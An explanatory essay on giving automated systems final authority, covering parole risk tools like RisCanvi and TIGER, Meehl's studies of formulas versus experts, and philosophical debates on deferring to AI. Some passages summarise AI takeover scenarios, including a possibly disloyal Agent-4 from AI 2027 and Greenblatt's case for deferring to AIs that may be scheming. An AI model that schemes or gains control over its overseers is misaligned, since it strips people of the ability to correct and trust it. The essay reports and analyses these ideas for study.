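# Two objections to giving automated systems the final say: that the view undermines itself, and that it poses a false choice

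## What it means to give a machine the last word

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that people should not overrule an automated system where it decides better than they do. They usually start from evidence that machines, even simple statistical formulas, often predict more accurately than human experts. One standard objection is that the view undermines itself, because the case for trusting the machine rests on the same human judgement that the view tells people to distrust. The other is that the view poses a false choice between machine and human, when the two can share a decision. How strong either objection is depends on what authority the last word gives a machine, and people use that phrase to mean quite different things.

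### One parole decision, five arrangements

Parole is release from prison before the sentence ends, usually under supervision. The people who decide on parole want to know, among other things, whether the prisoner will commit another crime, and several prison systems use software or scoring rules to estimate how likely that is. There are at least five ways to use such a tool in the decision.

An automated system can inform a decision without making it. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi scores each inmate on 43 risk factors. The judge in a parole case typically receives a report on where the prisoner is housed and how the prisoner has behaved. According to Euronews (2024), this report includes RisCanvi's conclusions about reoffending. The judge can give those conclusions a lot of weight or none. Information from a machine can be faulty, and an independent review of Tasmania's Parole Board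 covers any inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material in the board's business (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*).

A machine can also recommend an answer, leaving a person free to give a different one. RisCanvi works somewhat like this inside the prison service, where staff called validators confirm or change the risk level that the algorithm produces. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official named Camps says that a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it. Camps also says that the validators' level matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. The validators might agree that often because they check the score carefully and find it right, or because they have stopped checking. ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, calls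 the tool the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition, although it makes no decisions on its own.

A recommendation lapses if nobody takes it up, but under a stronger arrangement the machine's answer takes effect unless a person steps in. Michigan has something close to this, with a guideline score in place of AI. The Michigan Legislature allows the parole board to depart from the score only for "substantial and compelling objective reasons stated in writing", which cannot include race, gender or religion. The Michigan Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the rule to a prisoner named McBrayer. His score was +11, well above the threshold for a "high probability of parole", so the board had to release him unless it could give such reasons, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The board did not have the last word either. It had granted McBrayer parole in 2011, 2015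 and 2018, but none of those grants stood after the victim or the prosecutor appealed.

The machine could also decide at once, with people reviewing its decisions only afterwards. Suppose a system decides all year which prisoners to release. The following January, an auditor draws two hundred of its cases, finds out what became of the people it released, and counts the mistakes. This count is a *track record*, a measure of how often a judge or system was right on past cases whose outcomes people now know. The auditor can count much less for the prisoners it refused to release, since nobody can observe what they would have done outside. The auditor can have the system repaired or withdrawn, but a prisoner whom the system refused in March because of a clerical error has already spent the rest of the year in a cell.

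Louisiana has gone furthest in giving an automated score the final say. Since August 2024, Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) has allowed the parole committee to release only prisoners whom an approved risk assessment instrument rates as low risk. The state uses a scoring tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica compared two men with the same "moderate" rating and similar criminal histories. Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021, when the score was still one factor among several. A warden praised his work in prison, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a hearing set for September 2024, but two months before it he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible. About 13,000 people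 in the state's prisons have moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise qualify for parole.

Even in Louisiana, a TIGER rating is final only when it rules out release. Someone with a low rating must still meet other conditions. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists these, and they include 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and a unanimous vote of the panel.

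A verdict has *final authority* when people act on it and nobody may overrule it in the case at hand. TIGER's refusals have final authority, and so would the verdicts of the audited system, because the audit comes too late to change the case. A *mixed arrangement* is any way of dividing a decision between a person and a machine, such as advice, veto, sorting of cases or audit. The two terms overlap, because a system under audit is part of a mixed arrangement and still has final authority in each case.

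### Deciding, setting the goal, choosing the decider

When people talk about machines having the last word, they may have any of three powers in mind. These are final authority over a case, the power to set the goal, meaning what counts as a good decision, and the power to appoint or dismiss whoever decides. A football referee has only the first. The referee decides whether there was a foul, but did not write the rules and can be dropped by the league next season.

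A single clause of the Louisiana law contains all three. TIGER settles the case, at least when its rating rules out parole. The legislature set the goal when it made a low risk of reoffending a condition of parole. The secretary of the corrections department chooses the decider, since the rating must come from an instrument the secretary has approved.

Disputes about the goal can look like disputes about accuracy. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that the tool was meant to direct addiction counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. The score is based mostly on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and excludes efforts at rehabilitation in prison. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the parole board, cared more about what prisoners "had accomplished". Someone could accept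 every TIGER score as accurate and still agree with Marabella, because the disagreement is about what parole is for.

The power to appoint matters just as much when people make the decisions. ProPublica later reported that Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the 2024 law, has appointed five of the parole board's seven members. Two of those five vote for release in only about 21% of their cases.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

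Some AI forecasters are considering a much larger change than the use of risk scores. They use the word *handoff* for the transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems, up to and including decisions about how to run a society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and, according to Lawfare, executive director of the AI Futures Project, posted a draft essay on the subject in March 2026. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the word that people tend to conflate.

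A *decision-handoff* happens when people let AI systems make decisions on their own, either officially or because the human who is supposed to approve the decisions just goes along with them. A *trust-handoff* happens when people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to do it. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who accepts whatever code an AI proposes, unless it is obviously absurd, has handed over decisions about the code. If the AI could also have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice, the programmer has handed over trust as well.

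The large versions come from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In its September 2027, a company sets thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 to design their own successor. Agent-4 seems loyal, but if it is not, the world may end up under its control. This is a trust-handoff, even though human executives and politicians still give the orders. In one branch, by July 2028, an AI system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could object but doesn't, because every earlier objection ended with the committee agreeing that it had been wrong. At this point humans have handed over the decisions as well. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would do better to study the vizier.

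So a decision-handoff can happen without final authority, as when the committee keeps its right to overrule but never uses it. Final authority can also exist without a trust-handoff. Louisiana is probably an example, because TIGER binds the board but is a scoring tool with no plans of its own and cannot decide to betray anyone. This leaves open whether the officials who run it deserve trust.

Trustworthiness also does not settle whether to hand over decisions. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and make dismissal impossible. Another would always obey, and leave if told to, but could still be a bad choice because of different values or a greater willingness to take risks. In the terms used above, the first candidate threatens the board's power to dismiss, while the second leaves that power intact but may steer the organisation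 towards a different goal.

Kokotajlo treats both kinds of handoff as matters of degree, and readers of the draft raised difficult cases. One pointed out that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet people wouldn't normally say the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. Kokotajlo admitted some dissatisfaction with the terms and asked for better ones. Another reader described a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI. This starts to look like a disguised decision-handoff, and if it is one, even a machine that only informs can end up steering the outcome. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that handoffs may also be temporary, since AI systems might later hand decisions back, and recommends keeping human decision-making institutions intact in the meantime.

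### Deference, preemption and override

*Deference* means accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it, without checking the reasons for it. Most people defer to a pharmacist about whether two medicines can be taken together. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons when that person defers, and the same disagreement arises when people defer to machines.

Suppose a parole board member interviews a prisoner and estimates a 20% chance of reoffending, while a machine estimates 60%. Under *preemption*, an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons on the question, so a member who accepts the machine as an authority adopts the 60% estimate and disregards the interview. Under the *total evidence view*, an authority's verdict is one weighty reason that one combines with the reasons one already has. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defines a version of this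 view for AI, in which the system's output is a "contributory reason" that joins the user's other reasons. It adds that people must keep assessing the system's reliability instead of assuming it.

The total evidence view does not prescribe a formula, but a weighted average will do as an illustration. If the member gives the machine three quarters of the weight, the result is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

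If the board releases anyone below 55%, the prisoner stays in prison under preemption but goes free under the total evidence view, even though the machine and the interview are the same in both cases.

Preemption and total evidence are views about what to believe. An *override* is an action in which a person decides against the machine's verdict in a particular case. A Louisiana board member may be convinced that a rating is wrong but have no power to override it. A Catalan validator has the power to disagree but may defer every time. Switching to a different tool is not an override, because it changes how future cases are decided but leaves the present verdict in place.

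### Self-undermining views and false dilemmas

A view can undermine itself in three ways, and they do different amounts of damage.

The view that automated systems should have the final say may contradict itself, as "Every rule has an exception" does. That sentence is itself a rule, so if it is true, it must have an exception. The exception would be a rule without exceptions, which would make the sentence false.

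The view may instead lack support by its own standard. If someone reads on a website that nobody should believe anything they read on a website, the advice doesn't contradict itself and might even be good. But a reader who follows it needs a reason to accept it other than having read it there.

A view may also destroy its own support when people follow it. A patient takes tablets for high blood pressure, sees a month of normal readings, and concludes that the tablets are unnecessary. But the tablets kept the readings normal, so when the patient stops taking them, the readings rise and no longer support stopping.

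The *self-undermining charge* is the objection that accepting a view removes the grounds for accepting it. It applies to the website and the tablets, and does not require the view to contradict itself outright.

The *false-dilemma charge* is the objection that an argument works only because it leaves out available options. For example, someone might argue, "Either we drive to the airport or we miss the flight; we can't miss the flight; so we drive." The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false because there is also a train. The objection fails when the options cover every possibility, as "we drive or we don't drive" does. "We drive or we miss the flight" only sounds as complete. People also make the reverse mistake of proposing a middle way where there is none, such as half boarding a plane.

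Unless the claim contradicts itself outright, and so is false, a successful objection of either kind removes a reason for believing the conclusion without settling whether it is true. The patient may still have recovered, and a doctor could find that out by other means. The train may turn out to be full, in which case the family should drive after all.

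## The case for giving the machine the last word

People who want to give a machine final authority seldom write out their case as a formal argument. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. For some kind of decision, the system is right more often than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. When people disagree with the system, they cannot tell which of its verdicts are wrong.
3. So whenever they depart from its verdict, they should expect to be right less often.
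4. So its verdict should stand.

The second premise matters as much as the first. If a system is right nine times in ten, people who could spot the tenth case would do better to override it there. The last step also follows only if accuracy matters more than anything people lose by giving up the override. Anyone who shares Tony Marabella's view of parole could accept the first three lines about TIGER and still reject the fourth.

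### Meehl and the contest between experts and formulas

The evidence for the first premise goes back to a 1928 parole study of 3,000 Illinois offenders by the sociologist Burgess, which Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, crime and earlier offences, and simply counted the ones that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

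The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head or talks it over in a meeting. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a formula, table or computer program combines the evidence, and anyone who uses it on the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl argued that the mechanical method does at least as well as the clinical one, as it had in every study he found.

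The thesis is about how to combine evidence of any kind. A formula can include a nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. One item was a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatrists' own forecasts.

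Grove later extended Meehl's count in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. He and four colleagues published it in full in 2000, though Grove and Meehl had already reported the main results. The team looked for studies, published in English since the 1920s, that compared at least one human prediction about health or behaviour with at least one mechanical prediction. They found 136, containing 617 comparisons. The predictions covered things as different as medical diagnoses, bankruptcies and parole violations.

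To keep the comparison fair, the team left out studies in which the two methods were applied to different people, since one method might have had easier cases. They also left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict but the formula had to produce a prediction every time. In the remaining studies, the experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. The team counted one method as better only if its lead was comparable to 60% correct against 50%.

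The formulas predicted better than the experts in 64 studies, and the experts predicted better in 8. Neither clearly did better in the other 64. The eight studies that favored the experts had nothing obvious in common, and neither experience nor training made much difference to how well experts did against the formula. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight results to chance and to the experts' extra information. They admit that someone more sympathetic to the experts could read them as a sign that people are better at a few kinds of prediction.

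The ties support the formula mainly because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding a patient's case at a Veterans Administration staff conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. This is a good reason to use the formula but a weaker reason to forbid overrides. If a person and a formula are right equally often on a yes-or-no question, the person is right in half of their disagreements, so overriding the formula does not reduce accuracy.

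### Why formulas win, and what that means for overrides

Grove and Meehl say formulas do so well mainly because people are bad at judging how much each fact should count and don't weigh facts consistently from one case to the next.

In a 1970 study, the psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers, copying the weight the clinician tended to give each part of the test. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it copied. The equations used the clinicians' own weights but applied them the same way every time. The gain was small, though researchers have since found it in 15 studies of various tasks.

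Practice does not seem to close the gap. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges immediately whether they had been right, 861 times in all, and they still did much worse than an equation that added four equally weighted scores. Meehl thought none of this should surprise anyone. He compared it to a supermarket checkout, where the clerk adds up the prices instead of relying on a shopper's rough guess from looking over the trolley.

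Experts often reply that they would generally follow the formula and overrule it only when they saw something special about a case. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose an admissions committee and a formula each predict whether 1,000 students will pass their first year, and the formula gets 700 right while the committee gets 650. They agree on 800 of the students, so the formula's lead of 50 must come from the other 200. Each of those students either passes or fails, so exactly one of the two predictions is right. The formula must therefore be right about 125 of them and the committee about 75.

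If the committee overrode the formula in all 200 cases, it would correct 75 mistakes and make 125 new ones. If it could pick out the 75 and override only those, it would get 775 students right and beat the formula. The case for giving the formula final authority therefore depends on whether people can recognise their good overrides in advance. Grove and Meehl think they usually cannot. Experts tend to remember the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented and forget the mistakes they would have caused by overriding it.

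Meehl's own example shows that people are sometimes right to overrule a formula. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stay with 84%. Grove and Meehl say this override works because the cast is plain to see and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. When a parole board thinks it has found something special about a prisoner, it is usually less sure of the fact, and much less sure of what the fact implies.

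Grove and Meehl also concede a gap in their evidence. When an expert disagrees with a formula, the expert may have noticed something like a broken leg, or may just have weighed the usual facts badly. The studies don't separate the two cases, so deliberate overrides might be right more often than not without the results showing it. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had checked. They recommend a high threshold for overriding the formula, which is less than giving it final authority, since that would rule out overrides even for broken legs. Later experiments test overrides more directly by showing judges a formula's answer and letting them depart from it.

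### A bias against machine deciders

Most professionals went on trusting their own judgement anyway. Seventy years after Meehl's book, doctors still prefer their intuitions to automated aids, according to *Robophobia* (2022) by Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona. Woods thinks people are biased against machines that make decisions. They put up with enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines, and may reject self-driving cars over a single fatal crash.

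Woods says critics ask whether a machine has flaws when they should ask, "What is the alternative?" An algorithm that helps decide who gets bail will make mistakes, but so will the judge it replaces. He compares the critics to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk, without considering the risk of measles.

If the bias is real, it gives the second premise some support, because people who distrust machines in general will override them for bad reasons as well as good ones. Woods proposes two remedies that go well beyond better education. One is to make machines the default surgeons, judges and taxi drivers unless someone can show that a human would do the job better. A motor vehicle office, for example, could license robot drivers automatically and make human drivers apply for a special licence. The burden of proof would shift to humans, who could still meet it.

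The other remedy is to ban humans from some decisions. Woods reports the view that a fully automated car is the safest, an ordinary human driver comes second, and a human sharing control with the machine comes last, because the human stops paying attention. Where that is true, a human override is less safe than having no machine at all.

Woods is even willing to relax the first premise. He thinks there could be a case for allowing self-driving cars that are 20% worse than human drivers, if wide use would soon make them several times better. But he adds that a machine can only be "better" at some stated goal, and he thinks an algorithm is the wrong choice if people do not want to say what their goal is.

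### From being right more often to having authority

Being right more often does not obviously give anyone authority. A neighbour who is better with money than you are cannot order you to sell your car. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority can take surprisingly little more. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* quotes his principle, the normal justification thesis. The usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working things out alone. A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has good reason to avoid the rocks. If the captain will avoid them more reliably by following the local pilot's instructions, that is the normal ground for treating those instructions as binding.

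Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, the authority another person's belief has for me rests on my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what that person believes than by trying to figure the matter out myself.

Raz and Zagzebski both hold that an authority's verdict should preempt the follower's own reasons. Keren finds something similar in everyday trust. Parents who fill the house with hidden cameras do not trust the babysitter, however highly they rate her. But he distinguishes authority over action from authority over belief. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left creates a new reason to do so. An expert who says a bridge is unsafe can only pass on good reasons that already existed for thinking so. A machine that predicts reoffending is like the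 expert, and its authority cannot supply good grounds for a prediction that has none.

According to the *track-record argument*, the total evidence view makes people less accurate than always deferring would, because it still gives some weight to their own opinion. Raz's example is someone deciding whether to sell some shares, who knows only that a financial expert gets such decisions right more often. Or suppose the admissions committee respects the formula so much that it overrides it in only 40 of their 200 disagreements, but picks those 40 no better than chance. It should expect to be right in 15 of them, where the formula would have been right in 25. Its total would then be 690, which is better than the 650 it would get alone but worse than the 700 it would get by never overriding the formula.

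So giving one's own opinion enough weight to win some of the disagreements reduces accuracy if one cannot tell which ones it should win. The argument also depends on the two kinds of mistake being about equally bad. If selling good shares were far worse than keeping bad ones, a cautious investor might be right to ignore some of the expert's advice to sell, even though doing so would lead to more mistakes.

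*AI preemptionism* applies the argument to machines. *Epistemic Deference to AI* defines it as the view that, when people recognise an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should preempt their own reasons for and against a claim. The paper rejects the view, but first explains why it attracts people. An AI system does not get tired, has no career to protect, and may improve much faster than a human expert, who needs years to learn. The view especially appeals to people who know nothing about the question or whose evidence points both ways, since they have little to lose by setting their own reasons aside.

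Preemption leads naturally to final authority, because someone who has put aside all their own reasons has no basis left for overriding the system.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

Meehl's formulas each did one job, but in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a machine that would far outdo people at almost every kind of thinking. Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to such a machine whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* classes this as a heuristic, or rule of thumb.

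For Bostrom's machine, the first premise doesn't depend on a record of past successes, because greater ability is part of what "superintelligence" means. But people would still need evidence that a particular machine is a superintelligence and that it is telling them what it believes.

### An essay in favour of handing over most big decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the broadest case. It argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, and that people should choose systems that reflect on and revise their own values. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

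The essay first claims that AI could be more virtuous than people. Evolution did not shape humans to be good, but developers can aim for compassion and honesty directly, so AI systems may not face a comparable limit on how good they can become. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This impression comes from the answers models give, which are weaker evidence than good conduct in power would be. The essay accepts that the friendliness could be a facade, and says people should not hand over decisions until they are reasonably confident that it is not.

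The second argument is that people may not be intelligent enough to make some future decisions, such as how to share out the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop a small group from using new technology to destroy a civilisation. The third is that, if technology advances very quickly, some threats may require a faster response than any human can give.

All three stem from a worry about moral mistakes. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that ours is an exception. People give almost no thought to the suffering of wild animals, for instance, and might one day neglect enormous numbers of conscious computer programs. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a future based on a compromise among reasonable moral views might have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. A future that nobody steers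 by any moral view might have less than a tenth of the compromise's value, and Bentham's Bulldog expects this outcome if humans stay in charge. A gap this large makes almost any drawback of handing over power look small, so a reader who doubts the guesses has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

The essay sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

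- There is strong evidence that they are aligned, meaning here that they are not secretly scheming. This could come from consistently good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave, or from research that can read their motives.
- They are good at moral philosophy and want to find the truth. One test would be to ask professional philosophers whether the systems are better at it than the best humans.
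- They do not want to lock in their current values.
- Their preferences are coherent, and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. For most decisions to pass to them, they should be immensely more capable than people.
- They have done well in tests with lower stakes, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

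Only the last of these requires a track record of decisions. The others rely on signs that a system would decide well where nobody has yet counted its successes. For moral questions, it may be unclear what would count as a success, so the essay proposes asking sufficiently able AI systems what is valuable.

Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. The systems could then have the final say over particular decisions while people kept the power to dismiss the systems themselves.

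### Deferring because time has run out

Ryan Greenblatt makes a narrower claim in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He uses "deferring" for something close to a handoff, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He thinks this is probably the best available strategy if developers are in a great rush and cannot get more time, though he does not argue for that claim in the post. He also says that it would be hugely risky and that having more time would be far better.

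Greenblatt compares AI systems with the alternatives rather than requiring them to meet a high standard of wisdom or goodness. Human work may become too slow to matter, and a less careful developer may be about to take the lead. If time is short enough, he says, it could make sense as a last resort to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. An argument like this can therefore justify giving a machine power without showing that it deserves trust.

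Greenblatt and Bentham's Bulldog also disagree about how capable the machines should be. Bentham's Bulldog would wait for immense superiority before handing over most decisions. Greenblatt would start with systems only a little above the minimum ability the work requires, and probably no cleverer than top human experts, because he expects smarter systems to be harder to align and more likely to scheme. He hopes that the first systems, if they are good enough, will make their successors more trustworthy. He guesses that after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers.

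People would keep more power in his plan as well. The systems would remain *corrigible* to some group of humans, meaning they would follow the group's orders, be honest with it and let it change their instructions. Humans would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. In Bentham's Bulldog's plan, AI systems would eventually make most of those decisions too.

### How much each defender would hand over

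The most modest version of the case covers a single task. Grove and Meehl want a parole board to use a formula that has a good record of predicting parole violations, and they expect it to be rechecked every few years in case the world has changed. They defend formulas for many tasks, but each formula needs its own evidence for each task, since an equation that predicts college grades well may not predict suicide.

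AI preemptionism covers a whole domain, such as medical diagnosis, and Woods would give machines entire jobs. Both proposals require extrapolating further from a system's record. A system that reads ordinary chest scans better than doctors do has not yet shown that it can recognise a disease that was missing from its tests, and a surgeon or judge does many things besides predict. Woods would allow a human where someone can make a case for one, except in the settings where he would ban humans outright.

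Bostrom's principle and the handoff essay cover most high-stakes decisions. Greenblatt's plan covers nearly as many while the emergency lasts, but leaves the choice of long-term goals to people. At this scale, a count like Grove's 136 studies can no longer support the first premise, because many of the decisions would happen only once and some of their results might not be known for centuries.

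## The case for treating the machine's verdict as advice

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange rejects AI preemptionism in favour of the total evidence view. Defenders of that view agree that a reliable machine's verdict deserves a great deal of weight, but deny that it deserves all the weight.

Suppose a hospital has a system that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. Half of the patients who have an X-ray turn out to have pneumonia, and the system is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. When it reports pneumonia, the chance that the patient has it is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The doctor also has the result of a blood test, which the system never sees. The result is three times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it. If the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the blood test, the doctor should divide the odds by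 three:

9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1, or a 75% chance.

The doctor should still treat the patient for pneumonia, but with less confidence. If the result were 18 times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it, the odds of pneumonia would fall to 1 to 2, and the machine would probably be wrong. A doctor who ignored the blood test would stay 90% confident in both cases.

According to the track-record argument, giving any weight to one's own opinion makes one less accurate. But here the blood test gets only as much weight as it warrants, and it changes the verdict only when it is strong enough. The admissions committee in the earlier example lost accuracy because it could not tell when it should overrule the formula.

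A person's opinion can be useful even when it rests on the same facts as the machine's. The admissions formula was right for about 72% of students when the committee agreed with it (575 of 800), but for only 62.5% when the committee disagreed (125 of 200). On these numbers the committee should never overrule the formula, but its disagreement is still a sign that the formula is more likely to be wrong.

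Keren defends preemption for other reasons but uses a similar point against the track-record argument. An investor has to sell the shares or keep them, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the college formed no opinion about the 200 disputed students, it would make 225 mistakes instead of the formula's 300, though it would also give up 125 correct predictions. Suspending judgement doesn't help when the college has to admit or reject each student.

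### Whether a machine can be an authority at all

The dispute assumes that some machines are *epistemic authorities*, meaning sources whose views on a subject deserve special weight. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, says that being slightly more reliable is not enough. Someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Keren adds that being better than a bad judge is not enough either. If Al knows that he is very likely to be wrong about something, and that Sue is only slightly less likely to be, he gains no good reason to believe what she tells him.

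Lange borrows Jäger's definition of an authority, which requires someone to be in a much better position than another person to find the truth, and to be able and prepared to help. The other person must also correctly believe this. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify. Stricter definitions also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange replies that these definitions must be wrong, because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. A defender of the stricter definitions could answer that people rely on thermometers too, but don't treat them as experts.

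*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they lack. But a person who has learned to use a system well can form a "hybrid" with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, a patient should trust the doctor working with the X-ray system, and the system's accuracy alone does not oblige anyone to rely on it.

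In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison with human experts against another critic, Boisseau. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which it can be without being an expert. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that even "testimony" usually implies that a speaker intends to communicate, and current AI systems probably have no intentions. The philosopher Rico Hauswald would revise the definition of authority to include AI systems. Bell would keep the existing definitions and treat AI systems *as if* they were human witnesses, as a model for deciding when to rely on them.

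Whether the word "understanding" applies to a machine has little bearing on whether it should have final authority. A thermometer understands nothing, but a nurse should not overrule it by feeling the patient's forehead. Understanding matters more if experts need it to notice that a case is unusual, because a system without it would then need someone else to spot such cases.

### Uncritical deference

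Lange makes three objections to AI preemptionism, all adapted from the debate about human authorities. One is that it leads to uncritical deference, which is a problem because authorities do not know everything. Jäger illustrates this with a story from Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński was told to plan a long flight, and he calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed him. The instructor does not seem to have known Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

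Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the fullest defence of preemption. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein has almost certainly considered whatever Sara knows about the question, and has weighed it better than she could. If she adds her own reasons to his verdict, her confidence will differ at least slightly from his. That difference will most likely be a mistake, since she may have counted the same evidence twice or weighed it badly. Grundmann concludes that she should not use her own reasons at all. He compares them to the red appearance of an object under a red lamp, which stops being evidence that the object is red once people know about the lamp, however vivid it is.

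This argument covers only reasons that the expert has considered, as Grundmann himself says. His version of preemption would therefore let the doctor use the blood test. He and Jan Constantin also discuss people who can check an expert's claim for themselves. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say the layperson can rely on this observation because the question is no longer within the astronomer's expertise. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson saw the comet as predicted.

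The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption entirely. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. She later suggested that people would do better to follow an authority except when they know, or are sure, that it is wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel replies that laypeople can seldom know this, and that they often feel sure because they know so little about the subject.

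Lange thinks AI makes uncritical deference more likely. A system that has been right many times may seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. He presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens. People can check which factors a simple scoring tool considers. TIGER, for example, leaves out prisoners' efforts at rehabilitation, so even on Grundmann's view a parole board would not have to disregard what it knows about them. But when a system reads a patient's entire medical record, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular line affected the verdict.

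### Entrenchment under a bad authority

Another objection is that preemption can trap people under a bad authority. Lackey's examples, which Jäger discusses, include people whose thinking has been shaped by terrorists or white supremacists. They will choose their authorities accordingly, and if they set aside their own reasons, they may have no way to discover that those authorities are wrong.

Grundmann answers that preemption removes only laypeople's reasons within the authority's subject. They can still notice that other experts disagree, that the authority contradicts itself, or that its claims conflict with what other subjects have established. He applies this to verdicts that seem absurd. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can reject the advice because people would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. If a calculator displays "2+2=5",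 its user can appeal to what every textbook and mathematician says.

He does not think they may reject these verdicts merely for seeming absurd, since true claims can seem absurd too. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host then opens another door, knowing that the car is not behind it, and offers a chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, though switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

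Grundmann accepts the uncomfortable consequence that, in an isolated community with one doctor and no outside medical information, it could be rational to believe the doctor about the 4,000 pills. A patient might still need a second opinion before acting on something so dangerous. Jäger makes the general point that a thoroughly corrupted society may have no dissenting experts or obvious contradictions.

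Lange worries that AI could create this kind of isolation by controlling what people see. He also says AI systems lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is truer of an image classifier than of a chatbot, whose output can include expressions of doubt and reasons for its answer. However, those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

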